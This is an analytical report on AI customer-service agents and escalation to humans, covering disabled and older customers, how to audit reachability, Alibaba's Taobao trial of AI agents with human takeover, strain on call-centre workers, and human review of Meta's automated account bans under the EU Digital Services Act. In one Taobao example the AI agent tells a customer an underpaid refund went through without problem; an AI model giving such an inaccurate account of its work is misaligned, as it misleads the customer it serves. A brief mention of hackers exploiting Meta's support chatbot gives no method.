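Disabled customers are one such group. In July and August 2023, Which?, a British consumer organisation, surveyed 732 disabled people. Of those who had contacted customer service in the past year, 51% were unhappy with how long it took to reach someone who could help, almost double the share in the general population. Among those who had used a chatbot, 65% didn't find it accessible, and 43% of those who had phoned said the same about the call. The survey predates most companies' adoption of AI agents, so it shows where the older systems failed, not what has happened since.

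Customers often struggle to reach a person because they have to use a channel that is difficult for them. One customer told the insurer Legal & General about their speech impairment through its chat, and the company replied by email asking them to phone. A bank customer who struggles with phone calls got no answer through live chat and had to ring. Both companies had staff on the phone, so they might have scored full marks in a test of whether callers could reach a person.

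Older customers may be less likely to keep trying. Participants in the Japanese commission's hearings said that older people who struggle with digital devices give up and stop sending questions or complaints. If so, their problems are also missing from the complaint statistics. Consistent with this, the US Federal Trade Commission's easier complaint form brought the largest increases in complaints among people aged 70 and over. KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* reports that older and disabled people also make up much of the Social Security Administration's clientele, and describes how John McGing couldn't reach a human when he called on someone else's behalf.

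The effect on people who don't speak the language well is harder to judge, and neither Seoul's check nor the calls by Warren's staff measured it. The Japanese commission notes that describing a problem in writing is itself a hurdle, and it must be higher in a second language. An AI agent may serve these customers better than the old phone line did, because language models can converse in many languages, but customers lose that advantage if they are handed to a human agent who doesn't speak their language.

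### How to run an audit

A company, regulator or consumer group can use simple tools to measure whether customers can reach a person. It needs to contact support with realistic problems, through a range of channels and at different hours, under rules set before the first contact.

Testers should raise problems that the AI agent can't or shouldn't settle alone, such as a parcel that the courier wrongly recorded as delivered. They need genuine accounts and purchases, because the software may use customer data to decide where to send a case. They also need to vary the details. For Which?'s *Major retailers' online chat functions give dodgy faulty goods advice*, testers used chat services to contact most of the retailers at least five times, where they could reach staff, and asked about products bought at different times.

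A simple design tests ten problems through two channels in ten time slots spread over mornings, afternoons, evenings and weekends. Testing every combination once takes 200 contacts. The SSA calls show why the time slots matter.

Testers should all behave the same way, for example by asking for a person in plain words up to three times. If some shout or use tricks, the results will depend on who made the call. The audit must also define what counts as reaching a person. An offer of a transfer isn't enough, as Pollick's case shows, and a promised callback should count only if it comes. Voicemail shouldn't count either. One of Elliott's readers says five to ten minutes of prompts usually lead there.

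The time limit can change the result substantially. Warren's staff reached a person within an hour on 4 of 51 calls (8%), within two hours on 25%, and on 37% with no fixed limit. They gave up after between 45 minutes and three hours, so some of the abandoned calls might have succeeded with a longer wait. With a fixed limit, every tester gives up at the same point, and a call that hasn't reached a person by then counts as a failure. Fifteen minutes, the period in California's new law, would be a reasonable limit for an ordinary phone call. An urgent problem such as a stolen card needs a shorter limit.

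The audit should then score finding, connecting and resolving separately. Here is an invented result:

| Stage | Contacts | Share of previous stage | Share of all contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a way to ask for a person | 180 | 90% | 90% |
| Reached a person in time | 150 | 83% | 75% |
| Got the problem resolved | 105 | 70% | 53% |

A company that saw only the 53% wouldn't know whether to redesign its help page, hire more people or give its human agents more authority. In this example, resolving is the weakest stage, so improving what happens after a person answers would help more than shortening the queue.

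The 75% is an estimate, because another 200 contacts would give a slightly different result. The usual formula for a 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share that succeeded and n is the number of contacts. With p = 0.75 and n = 200, the margin is six percentage points, so the interval runs from about 69% to 81%. Halving the margin would take four times as many contacts.

This formula assumes that the contacts are independent, but they often aren't. Ten calls made on the same afternoon, for example, all face the same queue. The design above has 20 sessions, one for each combination of channel and time slot, with ten contacts in each. If results within a session have a correlation of 0.3, the 200 contacts provide only as much information as about 54 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 63% to 87%. Spreading the contacts over more days brings the interval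 closer to the first one at no extra cost.

Comparing groups of customers requires larger samples. If the true rates of reaching a person were 75% in one group and 65% in the other, a study would need about 330 independent contacts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 100 in each, it would probably miss the difference. An auditor could pair testers who contact the company about the same problem at the same time, with one writing fluently and the other in simple, imperfect sentences. Pairing can reduce the number of contacts needed because both testers face the same queue.

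Test contacts also take up human agents' time. If 150 of them last ten minutes each, that is 25 hours of work, and a small team's real customers would notice if the tests all came in one day.

A company auditing itself can compare each test contact with its log. If the tester waited 15 minutes and reached nobody, but the log records an escalation, the company should correct its reporting before relying on the escalation rate. An outside auditor usually can't see the logs but can publish the result of every contact, as Warren's office did, so others can check the totals and look for patterns by hour or channel.

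## Does the person who takes over put things right?

An audit can show how often customers get a problem solved after they reach a person, but not whether they would have done better with a person from the start. Alibaba tested this on Taobao in August 2024 by randomly assigning some workers to supervise its new AI agent and others to continue without it.

### The Taobao experiment

Wang and colleagues analysed the trial, which covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba had 302 of the workers supervise the AI agent, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. The AI agent ran for 17 days, after two weeks in which neither group used it. Alibaba had labelled 5.8% of the chats as suitable for AI, and the supervisors handled all their other chats themselves. Workers typically had about three chats open at once.

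Wang and colleagues compared how each group's results changed once the AI agent was running. On the chats suitable for AI, the average duration fell by about 15%, and ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Repeat contacts within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about half a point to a rise of about five. When they grouped the data by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 percentage points and statistically significant. These figures are compatible with their conclusion that the AI agent had little effect on whether problems got solved, but fit a small deterioration better.

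Across the whole trial, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within a week. Some of those customers may just have been checking on a refund that was on its way, but an AI agent could match the workers' record and still leave many people without a solution.

Workers took over 7,541 of the 11,507 chats that the AI agent started, or about two-thirds. The averages therefore mix chats that the AI agent finished alone with chats that needed a person.

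### Which takeovers worked

Wang and colleagues sorted the AI agent's chats into four groups. In technical escalations, the monitoring software detected that the customer wanted something the AI agent couldn't do, for instance because the customer had changed the subject. In emotional escalations, it detected frustration or doubts about the service. In the third group, the supervisor stepped in before the software raised an alarm. In the fourth, the AI agent finished the chat alone.

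The researchers estimated what a person would have achieved by matching 11,069 of these chats with chats that workers in the other group had handled from the start. The paired chats involved similar problems, customers and workers, and the customers sounded about equally upset and urgent in their first messages.

| How the chat went | Chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
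| Technical escalation | 4,879 | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 954 | 50% longer | Up 6.0 points | Down 0.93 |
| Takeover by the supervisor | 1,362 | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
| No escalation | 3,874 | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

The durations here differ from those in the paper because Wang and colleagues report changes in the natural logarithm of duration as if they were percentages. They report a 64.6% reduction for chats that the AI agent finished alone, but a change of −0.646 in the logarithm means that these chats typically lasted about 0.52 (e^−0.646) times as long as the matched chats, a reduction of 48%.

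Technical escalations turned out well. The customers spent longer in the chat, but they came back no more often than customers who dealt with a person from the start, and they gave about the same ratings. In one example from the paper, a customer had paid 653 for a product and was refunded only 598. The AI agent replied that the refund had gone through without any problem. The worker who took over asked for the order number, found a service fee that the customer hadn't claimed, and refunded the rest during the same chat.

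Emotional escalations went much worse. Ratings were almost a point lower, and repeat contact was six percentage points higher, or about 57 more customers out of 954. Chats that a supervisor took over early fell in between. Their customers were still less satisfied than those who had dealt only with a person, but if anything, fewer of them contacted support again.

### Why late rescues fail

Wang and colleagues propose two connected reasons. Emotional escalations tended to happen late in the chat, after the customer's frustration had built up, and workers then made less effort to put things right.

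After taking over, workers seemed to put less effort into emotional escalations than technical ones. They sent an average of 8.9 messages in emotional escalations, compared with 10.0 in technical ones. A language model also rated the workers' messages, and its scores largely agreed with those of two trained assistants on a sample. It rated 44% of workers in emotional escalations as proactive, for instance because they explained something without being asked, compared with 58% in technical escalations. Workers in emotional escalations also asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions, though they showed about as much empathy as in other takeovers.

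Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, attributes this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they believe their actions make no difference. She says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers try less because they know how hard it is to turn such a conversation around.

That explanation is plausible, but the data don't show what the workers were thinking. A worker who joins late may ask fewer questions because the AI agent has already asked them, and an angry customer may leave before the worker can offer much. The difference in reply times was only about one second, which could easily be chance.

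Pay may also have contributed. Alibaba paid workers by the number of chats for those suitable for AI, but multiplied their pay by a quality-based bonus for those that weren't. A worker with three chats open therefore had a financial reason to spend the most effort on a customer the AI agent had never spoken to. The same incentive applied to technical escalations, so it can't explain the whole difference, but workers are probably most tempted to do the minimum when a chat looks difficult to rescue.

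If late handoffs are the main problem, a company should set its software to react to the first signs of irritation. Supervisors' early takeovers succeeded, which supports this, but supervisors could choose which chats to enter and may have picked customers they thought they could still help. Alibaba could test the effect of timing separately by lowering the alarm threshold for a random half of its chats and comparing the results.

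### How far the results can be trusted

Alibaba randomly chose which workers would supervise the AI agent, so the overall effects on speed and ratings are reliable. It didn't randomly assign chats to the four groups, so the results for each group are less certain.

The matching accounts only for how a chat began. By definition, every customer in the emotional group became upset or suspicious during the chat, while many of their matched counterparts, who began in a similar mood, presumably stayed calm. Some customers in the emotional group would have become angry with a human worker too, for instance because the rules didn't allow the refund they wanted. The true harm from the AI agent and the late takeover is therefore probably smaller than it appears in the table.

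For chats without an escalation, the bias is probably in the opposite direction. Nothing in these chats went wrong badly enough to set off an alarm, yet customers still rated them 0.86 points lower. Technical escalations probably include some unusually difficult problems. If so, the workers did even better than their matching results imply.

Weighted by size, the four groups' changes in ratings average −0.45, close to the −0.41 in the full randomised experiment. But their changes in repeat contact average only 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 in the experiment. The gap could be chance, but it is another reason not to conclude that repeat contact stayed the same.

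Customers rated only 17% of all chats. The share was 23% in the emotional group and its matched chats and 15–17% in the other groups, which suggests that angry customers were more likely to leave a rating. If so, the fall of 0.93 points overstates how unhappy the whole group was. Alibaba recorded repeat contact for every chat, so those figures don't have this weakness.

Most of the cases the AI agent finished alone were simple. About 73% involved payments, and only 3% involved returns, exchanges and other after-sales problems. After-sales problems made up 20% of technical escalations. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how well the AI agent would have handled a dispute over a missing parcel.

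The AI agent also dates from May 2024, and current models are far more capable. A newer agent would probably need a person for fewer than two-thirds of its chats and might notice frustration sooner. Better technology is less certain to change how workers treat an angry customer who is transferred to them late.

The trial also made escalation look better than it would if customers had to wait, because the supervisor could step in without sending them to a queue. If a customer waits 40 minutes after the handoff, even a technical escalation could turn into an emotional one.

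### Specialist supervisors or mixed roles

A company that wants faster takeovers could have some workers only supervise AI agents. Wang and colleagues expect these specialists to spot frustration earlier and be more willing to deal with it. But they would spend all day with customers the AI agent has annoyed. Lu asks, "Who wants that?" and suggests giving them additional training, incentives and recognition. Specialists might also gradually become less familiar with ordinary customer problems, since they would no longer handle any from start to finish.

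Alibaba tried only the mixed arrangement, in which the same people supervised the AI agent and handled other customers. Those other customers' ratings rose by 0.09 points, and their chats became about 2% shorter. Wang and colleagues attribute this to supervisors paying these customers more attention, since they switched away from them less often. But the time spent away fell by only about six seconds per chat, and the average in the trial was 213 seconds.

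The gain was small, but it applied to 94% of the chats, so it offset the lower ratings for the AI agent. If both effects stayed the same size, the average rating would start to fall once chats suitable for AI exceeded about 18% of the total. Giving AI a larger share would also free more of the workers' attention, so 18% is a rough guide at best. But a company that hands most of its support to AI can't assume its results will resemble those of a trial in which AI's share was 5.8%.

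### Other experiments with AI and human agents

A human agent can also get the blame for a chatbot's failure. In a year-long experiment with 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations, Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas studied software that suggests replies to human agents. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, the software helped agents reply 22% faster and write more empathetic and informative messages. But when customers had just come from a failed chatbot, a very fast reply made them suspect they were still talking to a bot, and their mood improved when the agent took longer.

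The human agent could show the customer that somebody has read the case by mentioning a detail that a careless bot would have missed. This would be better than building in an artificial pause, which would make the customer wait.

The software did little for customers with repeat complaints. Agents answered them quickly, but the customers' mood barely improved because the complaints came from continuing problems, such as recurring delivery failures, that no wording could fix.

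Alibaba found a similar limit when it tested an AI assistant for its human workers in January and February 2024, before it introduced the AI agent. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, describe a randomised trial with 5,940 workers who had been in the job for less than a year. At the start of each chat, the assistant suggested what the problem was and how to solve it, and the worker could send, edit or ignore the suggestion. Workers used the assistant in about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using it shortened a chat by about 4% and raised the rating by 0.18 points.

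The assistant had no measurable effect on whether customers came back within three days. Ni and colleagues offer the convincing explanation that it helped workers understand and explain the problem but didn't let them do anything new about it. Alibaba's rules on what workers could grant stayed the same.

The assistant even seems to have made the best workers worse. Among the fifth of workers with the highest customer ratings before the trial, access to the assistant lowered ratings by 0.28 points and increased repeat contact by 0.9 percentage points. These workers spent more time away in other chats, perhaps because the assistant disrupted a routine that already worked. The estimated effect of using it in every chat is a 1.5-point fall in ratings, which seems too large for a couple of suggested messages, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size. The result matters for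 escalation because a company would naturally send its hardest cases to these workers.

Voice systems can improve service even when they sometimes fail. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment at a telecommunications company that replaced its phone menu with voice-based AI. The change led to a lasting drop in complaints and only a temporary rise in demand for human agents. But callers complained more and asked for a person more often when the software misheard them. The experiment compared the AI with a phone menu, which is much easier to improve on than a person.

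Some evidence from debt collection suggests that people who take over from AI can make up for much of its poorer performance, but not all of it. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms*, found that AI callers were substantially worse than people at getting late borrowers to pay. Bringing in human callers after six days closed much of the gap. Yet a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment, and they were more likely to miss later ones.

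But the case for human callers isn't settled. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports two randomised experiments in which AI callers collected 49–94% more than human callers when the emotion in the AI's voice or words suited the situation. Borrowers didn't know these callers were AI. Debt collection is nearly the reverse of customer support, since the company wants something from the borrower. Choi and colleagues' result makes it plausible that a human takeover can't fully undo a poor first contact, but a support team would have to test that on its own customers.

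### Harder work for the people who remain

When AI takes the simple contacts, human agents lose the easy conversations that let them recover between difficult ones. Jeannie Walters, a customer service consultant, says "There are no easy calls anymore" in Outsource Accelerator's *AI adds burden on customer service agents, experts warn*. She adds that overloaded agents rely on their scripts, which makes them sound less empathetic. In a Gartner study cited in the same article, 60% of workers didn't want more complex tasks.

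Cresta's *The Hybrid CX Organization* (2026) reports that 93% of 300 customer service leaders also said the calls their staff handled were getting more complex. Cresta, which sells AI for contact centres, also reports that AI alone fully handled only 9% of conversations, which suggests that AI can't be the whole explanation. Suppose 100 calls average six minutes, and AI takes nine that would have lasted three minutes each. The other 91 would average 6.3 minutes, an increase of only 5%. Older forms of self-service have probably removed many more of the easy questions, or the leaders may be describing a small but noticeable change.

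Workers in South Korea report a clearer deterioration. The research institute of the Federation of Korean Trade Unions surveyed 168 call-centre workers between September and November 2025. Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*, reports that 60.8% of them said their conditions had worsened after AI arrived, and 63.1% had dealt with complaints about the AI itself. Average daily complaints per worker rose 18%, from 8.55 to 10.08. One worker described spending an extra hour after each shift on paperwork from calls.

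Some call centres in the sample didn't use AI. Judging by the percentages, about 130 of the respondents worked with it. Even if the union's sample was representative, the 60.8% has a margin of error of about eight points. Workers also had to remember how many complaints they used to get. The survey is reasonable evidence that many of these workers found the change unpleasant, but it can't show how much of the increase AI caused.

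Sean O'Brady, who studies call-centre work at McMaster University in Canada, attributes the strain to companies making it harder to reach a person and then having staff keep telling callers to use the automated systems. Callers arrive angry, and workers have to promote the systems that angered them. Interviewed for *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026), O'Brady also says that many call-centre workers take medication and that more of them need stress leave, though he gives no figures.

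AI can also make the work more pleasant. For *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, Zhang and Narayandas asked agents at an American meal-delivery company how happy they felt at the end of each working day in 2021. The company was introducing software that suggested chat replies, and randomly chose when each chat agent would get it. Agents who worked only in chat became happier, especially newer ones and those who had been performing poorly.

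Agents became less happy on days when they also answered emails or phone calls. Zhang and Narayandas think the software had raised agents' expectations, so work without it felt worse. The software also made agents less likely to report being very happy. In interviews, agents said they found solving customers' problems rewarding, and the researchers suspect that clicking on suggested replies took away some of that reward.

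The software in that study helped people with all kinds of chats. An AI agent that takes the simple chats and leaves the angry customers to people could affect their mood quite differently, and the Taobao trial didn't measure this effect.

### How beginners learn the job

New support staff have traditionally started with order updates and password resets before moving on to disputes. An AI agent takes many of the simpler cases they would have practiced on.

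Advice from software can make up for some of the practice that beginners lose. In the year-long experiment with suggested replies, the software gave agents the equivalent of nearly five months of experience, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. It would have cut a brand-new agent's response time by an estimated 70%. At Alibaba, too, the lowest-rated workers gained the most from the assistant.

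Neither result shows that the beginners learned anything they could use without the software. A new agent who sends a good suggested reply may understand why it is good, or may just have clicked on it. To find out, a company could switch the suggestions off for a week and see whether agents who had used them did better than equally experienced agents who hadn't.

A harder mix of cases might speed up learning. Suppose a beginner takes 40 calls a day and two are delivery disputes. If AI takes over 80% of the company's calls but none of the disputes, disputes will make up a quarter of the calls that remain. Even if the beginner manages only 24 calls a day because the harder calls take longer, six will be disputes. The beginner gets three times as much practice with the cases that matter most, but has to start with them on the first day.

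Companies may decide to hire people who already have the skills. Gartner (2026) found that 84% of customer service leaders planned to add skills to the agent's role and change the kind of people they hire. If companies stop hiring beginners as a result, they will eventually run short of experienced people to hire from each other.

Keeping some simple cases for trainees to practice on would be fairly cheap. A company could send each trainee 200 contacts that its AI agent could have handled. At $13.50 for a contact with a person and $1.50 for one with AI, this would cost an extra $2,400 per trainee. Customers who wanted a person would presumably be happy to volunteer to talk to a trainee.

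Experienced agents could also lose skills, particularly if they spend their time watching AI agents instead of helping customers. Wang and colleagues raise this possibility, but the 17-day trial was too short to observe it.

### Authority to make an exception

In Ni and colleagues' data from Alibaba, workers identified the customer's problem after an average of 36 seconds, while the whole chat lasted nearly eight minutes. The rest took longer partly because workers had to get the seller or another of the company's systems to approve a solution. A quicker diagnosis can save only a few seconds, but letting workers approve solutions themselves could save minutes and, in some cases, would decide whether the customer gets a solution at all.

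The experiments described here tested faster replies, better wording and different ways of dividing the work. None tested giving human agents the power to grant customers more. The closest evidence comes from O'Brady, who told Isaacs that his team's surveys show better service where workers have the autonomy to use their experience and don't fear punishment. But well-run companies may trust their staff and also serve customers well for other reasons, so the surveys can't prove that autonomy caused the better service.

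Closer monitoring could discourage agents from using whatever authority they have. Managers used to listen to a sample of calls, but O'Brady notes that they can now search AI-made transcripts for every mistake a particular worker makes. An agent who bends a rule for a customer with a good case therefore leaves a record of it. Some union agreements limit such monitoring. In cases O'Brady's team examined in Germany and Italy, employers can monitor teams but not individuals.

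A company could test the value of authority by letting a random half of its human agents spend up to $50 per case on exceptions. Suppose those agents handle 1,000 cases a month and make exceptions in 100 of them, at an average of $30 each, for a total cost of $3,000. If this prevents 150 repeat contacts at $13.50 each, the company saves about $2,000. It would break even if the exceptions also kept seven customers who would otherwise have left, each worth $150 in future profit.

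## Does human review change decisions that an automated system has made?

A human agent can grant a customer an exception without anyone admitting a mistake. But when a customer contests an adverse decision, such as a suspended account, a refused claim or a refused loan, someone at the company has to conclude that its own system was wrong and reverse the decision. The customer may also have lost the account they need to contact support.

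Both problems arise when a social media platform suspends an account. The user can lose friends, photographs and income overnight. But the person asking for the account back may be the scammer the platform meant to keep out, or a hacker posing as the owner. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that in May 2026 hackers used the AI support chatbot of Meta, Instagram's owner, against 34,000 Instagram accounts. A platform therefore can't restore every account on request, and somebody has to look at the case.

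### Mistaken bans at Meta

In the summer of 2025, users in several countries reported that Meta was disabling accounts in waves, often without a clear reason. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a blog article that draws on press reports, says Meta acknowledged a technical error affecting some Facebook groups that June, after parenting, birdwatching and gaming groups received violation notices. The complaints continued in 2026, and several Berlin clubs lost their Instagram pages that spring. Wells's *Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after unexplained suspensions* (2026) reports that by late September Meta had restored the accounts of several LGBTQ+ venues, publications and community figures after a series of suspensions.

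Some people got their accounts back only after a journalist intervened. Madison Archer, an Australian beautician, had spent nine years building an Instagram account for her business. Meta disabled it after she shared a video of herself and her daughter, and rejected her prompt appeal. It restored the account and apologised after ABC News got in touch. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the New York Times intervened. Meta evidently had people who could recognise these mistakes, but ordinary appeals either didn't reach them or didn't persuade them.

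Meta disabled the 20-year-old Facebook profile and the Instagram accounts of Jasmine Ault of Toronto. Within minutes of her appeal, Meta closed her case and wouldn't let her appeal again. She then paid $14.99 for Meta Verified, a subscription that offers enhanced support, but got another chatbot, which closed her ticket. She still hadn't reached a person when the Canadian Press reported her case in September 2026. Meta hasn't said publicly why it disabled the accounts. It may have had a good reason, but Ault couldn't respond to the accusation because nobody had explained it to her.

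Reporters look for people whose appeals failed, so these cases can't show how often appeals fail. Meta says that its newer moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff, and that older tools banned all five accounts the New York Times asked about. If the 13% figure is right, going back to human moderators would increase the number of wrongful bans. But the newer tools would still make 87 mistakes for every 100 the staff made, and people who were wrongly banned would need an appeal that works.

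It is unclear how much of that appeal a person handles. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that AI would do more of the enforcement but that people would keep "a key role" in appeals of disabled accounts. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) promises that expert teams make the final decision. Months later, according to Constantin, the company laid off thousands of employees, including some who had done this work. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* ("At the Mercy of Meta's Arbitrariness") that Meta didn't answer when the German news site netzpolitik.org asked whether human review of an appeal was guaranteed. A reply within minutes leaves little time to examine 20 years of posts, though it doesn't prove that no person was involved.

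### From notice to court in the EU

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives users of online platforms several ways to contest a suspension. As a first step, Article 17 requires the platform to give the user clear and specific reasons, because users can't explain a post without knowing which one caused the suspension.

Fran Soza Martínez, a journalist in Berlin, lost two Instagram accounts because they were linked to a Facebook account that Meta had disabled. He told Ströbele Romero that Meta gave no concrete reason in its email. When he followed the link to appeal, he read that Meta was checking his documents, although he hadn't submitted any. Meta says it gives the reasons the law requires. Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025, most often about account or service restrictions without adequate reasons, and opened 26 proceedings, according to InternetUA's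 *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026) ("Your Instagram Account Can Be Blocked Without Explanation").

Article 20, as set out in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, covers appeals to the platform itself. A platform must reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint shows that the content was allowed or that the user's conduct didn't warrant the penalty. It must give reasons for its answer. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not take them "solely on the basis of automated means". The article sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't list what the staff must read.

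Under Article 21, the user can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform pays most of the cost, and users usually pay nothing. The platform has to engage with the body in good faith, but it doesn't have to accept its decision.

Even in the EU, some of the worst cases fall outside this system. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body in Dublin, doesn't take disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so it couldn't have heard a case like Archer's or Rodney's. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, can't take users' appeals about disabled accounts. Meta itself referred the Board's first case about a permanent ban, and in June 2026 the Board upheld the ban because the user had threatened a journalist.

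According to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the case drew more than 750 public comments, mostly from people who had lost their own accounts. Some had opened a new account just to pay for Meta Verified, and Meta disabled that account too, because banned users may not open new ones. The Board wants platforms to let people who are locked out see the reasons, appeal, and put their side in writing.

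A user can also go to court for a binding order, but this takes more time and money than most accounts are worth. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, point out that a well-reasoned ruling from an outside body can help a user decide whether to sue. The body needs to have seen the evidence to do this, and it often has not.

### How often reviewers reverse decisions

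Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026). Users had contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own appeals, according to Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026), so about 30% of the challenges succeeded. The total includes removed posts and reduced visibility as well as suspended accounts, and it doesn't show how many of the reversals came from a person rather than from software checking the case again.

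The outside bodies handle far fewer cases. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. The centre ruled for the user in 9,092 of them, or 88%. But 7,378 of those were default decisions, which it makes when a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days. Default decisions don't show whether the platform's original decision was wrong. In the 2,907 cases it could review, the centre overturned the platform's decision in 1,714, or 59%.

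Even the 59% figure is weak evidence about punished users, because most of the reviewed cases came from people who wanted a platform to remove someone else's post.

| Type of decision | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| All types, by the platforms themselves (Pingen) | 165 million | About 30% |
| Post left up, by an outside body (Appeals Centre Europe) | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Post removed, by an outside body (Appeals Centre Europe) | Nearly 600 | 52% |
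| Account suspended, by an outside body (Appeals Centre Europe) | Under 150 | 35% |

The last row is the most relevant here but the least reliable, because the centre could review fewer than 3% of the more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts. Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 cases. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the post that had led to the ban, or sent the text of the user's profile instead. Platforms may find it easiest to supply evidence when the violation was obvious. If so, the share of wrongful suspensions among the other cases would be higher than 35%.

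User Rights, a certified body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings. This figure includes rulings against platforms that did not respond. Where User Rights expected a platform to supply the content it had restricted, it had to decide 66% of cases with information missing, and it ruled for the user in nearly all of those. When it carried out a substantive legal review, it rejected the platform's assessment 72.1% of the time. These numbers come from Eder and colleagues, some of whom work for User Rights and so have an interest in showing that the system is useful.

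They also report what happened afterwards, which matters more to the user. TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, but Meta did so in about 13%. Users got what they asked for in 69% of cases against TikTok and in fewer than 7% against Meta. A user can therefore win against Meta and still not get the account back. Appeals Centre Europe can't give comparable figures because platforms don't consistently tell it whether they carried out its decisions.

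Platforms' own data also need caution. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 with the EU's public database of moderation decisions and finds problems at all eight. Facebook and Instagram, for example, reported heavy use of full automation, but none of their entries in the database recorded a fully automated decision. Someone using the database to check whether software alone had suspended an account would get the wrong answer.

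### Why appeals are not a random sample

People who did nothing wrong are probably more likely to appeal, so a 30% reversal rate on appeal doesn't mean that 30% of all decisions were wrong.

Suppose a platform suspends 1,000 accounts, 100 of them wrongly. If 80% of the wrongly suspended users appeal and 20% of the rightly suspended users do, there are 80 justified appeals and 180 unjustified ones. Reviewers who made no mistakes would reverse 80 of the 260, or 31%, although only 10% of the suspensions were wrong.

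A worse platform could report the same reversal rate. If 200 of the 1,000 suspensions were wrong, people with the same appeal habits would file 160 justified appeals and 160 unjustified ones. If reviewers recognised only 100 of the mistakes, they would reverse 100 of the 320 suspensions appealed, which is also 31%. Readers therefore can't tell from the rate alone how many mistakes the system makes or how good the reviewers are.

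The number of reversals is more useful than the reversal rate. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, treats this number as a minimum count of mistakes. If the reviewer applies the same rules to the same evidence, each reversal is a mistake the platform has admitted, regardless of who chose to appeal. In the paper's example, a platform removes a million posts and later restores 47,000. At least 4.7% of the removals were then wrong, which exceeds the platform's target of 3%. Some posts may have been restored as a goodwill gesture or because of new evidence, but these would have to make up more than 36% of the reversals for the platform to meet its target.

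A low number of reversals does not prove that an automated system makes few mistakes, because a platform that hides its appeal button will record fewer reversals even if it makes just as many mistakes.

Companies can also make their error rates look lower by reporting mistakes as a share of all content rather than of removals. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote in January 2025 that one or two in every ten removals the month before may have been mistakes. Meta has since reported that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of the content people produce on Facebook and Instagram, according to SmarterArticles. Both figures can be true. If people publish 10,000 posts and the platform removes 50 of them, eight by mistake, it has wrongly removed 0.08% of the posts, but 16% of its removals were wrong. Meta also seems to have improved, since it reported halving its enforcement mistakes in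 the United States in early 2025, although a bug briefly more than doubled its false positives late that year.

### Reviewers who defer to the system

A person can take part in every appeal and still change very few decisions. The legal requirement that a decision not be "solely" automated is easy to meet if a reviewer only has to click "confirm".

The volume of appeals gives platforms a reason to keep reviews short. If a person had spent one minute on each of the 165 million contested decisions, the platforms together would have needed about 800 full-time reviewers, each working 1,700 hours a year, for the two years. At 15 minutes per case, they would have needed about 12,000.

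More time might not be enough. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and compared the oversight they call for with research on how people behave. Much of that research concerns automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system and check less for oneself. London police, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. In studies, automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its result sometimes made people trust it more when it was wrong.

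People also overrule algorithms in the wrong cases. Judges in several parts of the United States often rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, and so detained more people. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that reviewers improve decisions.

Green concludes more broadly that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. The requirement reassures the public that a flawed system is safe to use, and it shifts the blame for errors from the managers who chose the system to the employees who operate it. A right to human review after the decision has further weaknesses, since the affected person has to know about it, ask for it and wait while the harm continues. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before adopting it.

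The argument fits suspended accounts fairly well. A platform that promises human review of every appeal may find it easier to defend a system that bans too many people, and the reviewer with a minute per case will get the blame for mistakes caused by settings someone else chose. But Green's evidence comes mostly from people who received an algorithm's advice before deciding. In an appeal, the reviewer can also hear from the person affected, who may know, for example, that the video shows her own daughter. This advantage disappears if the platform doesn't let the user explain, which is a good reason for the Oversight Board's proposal to let users give written reasons.

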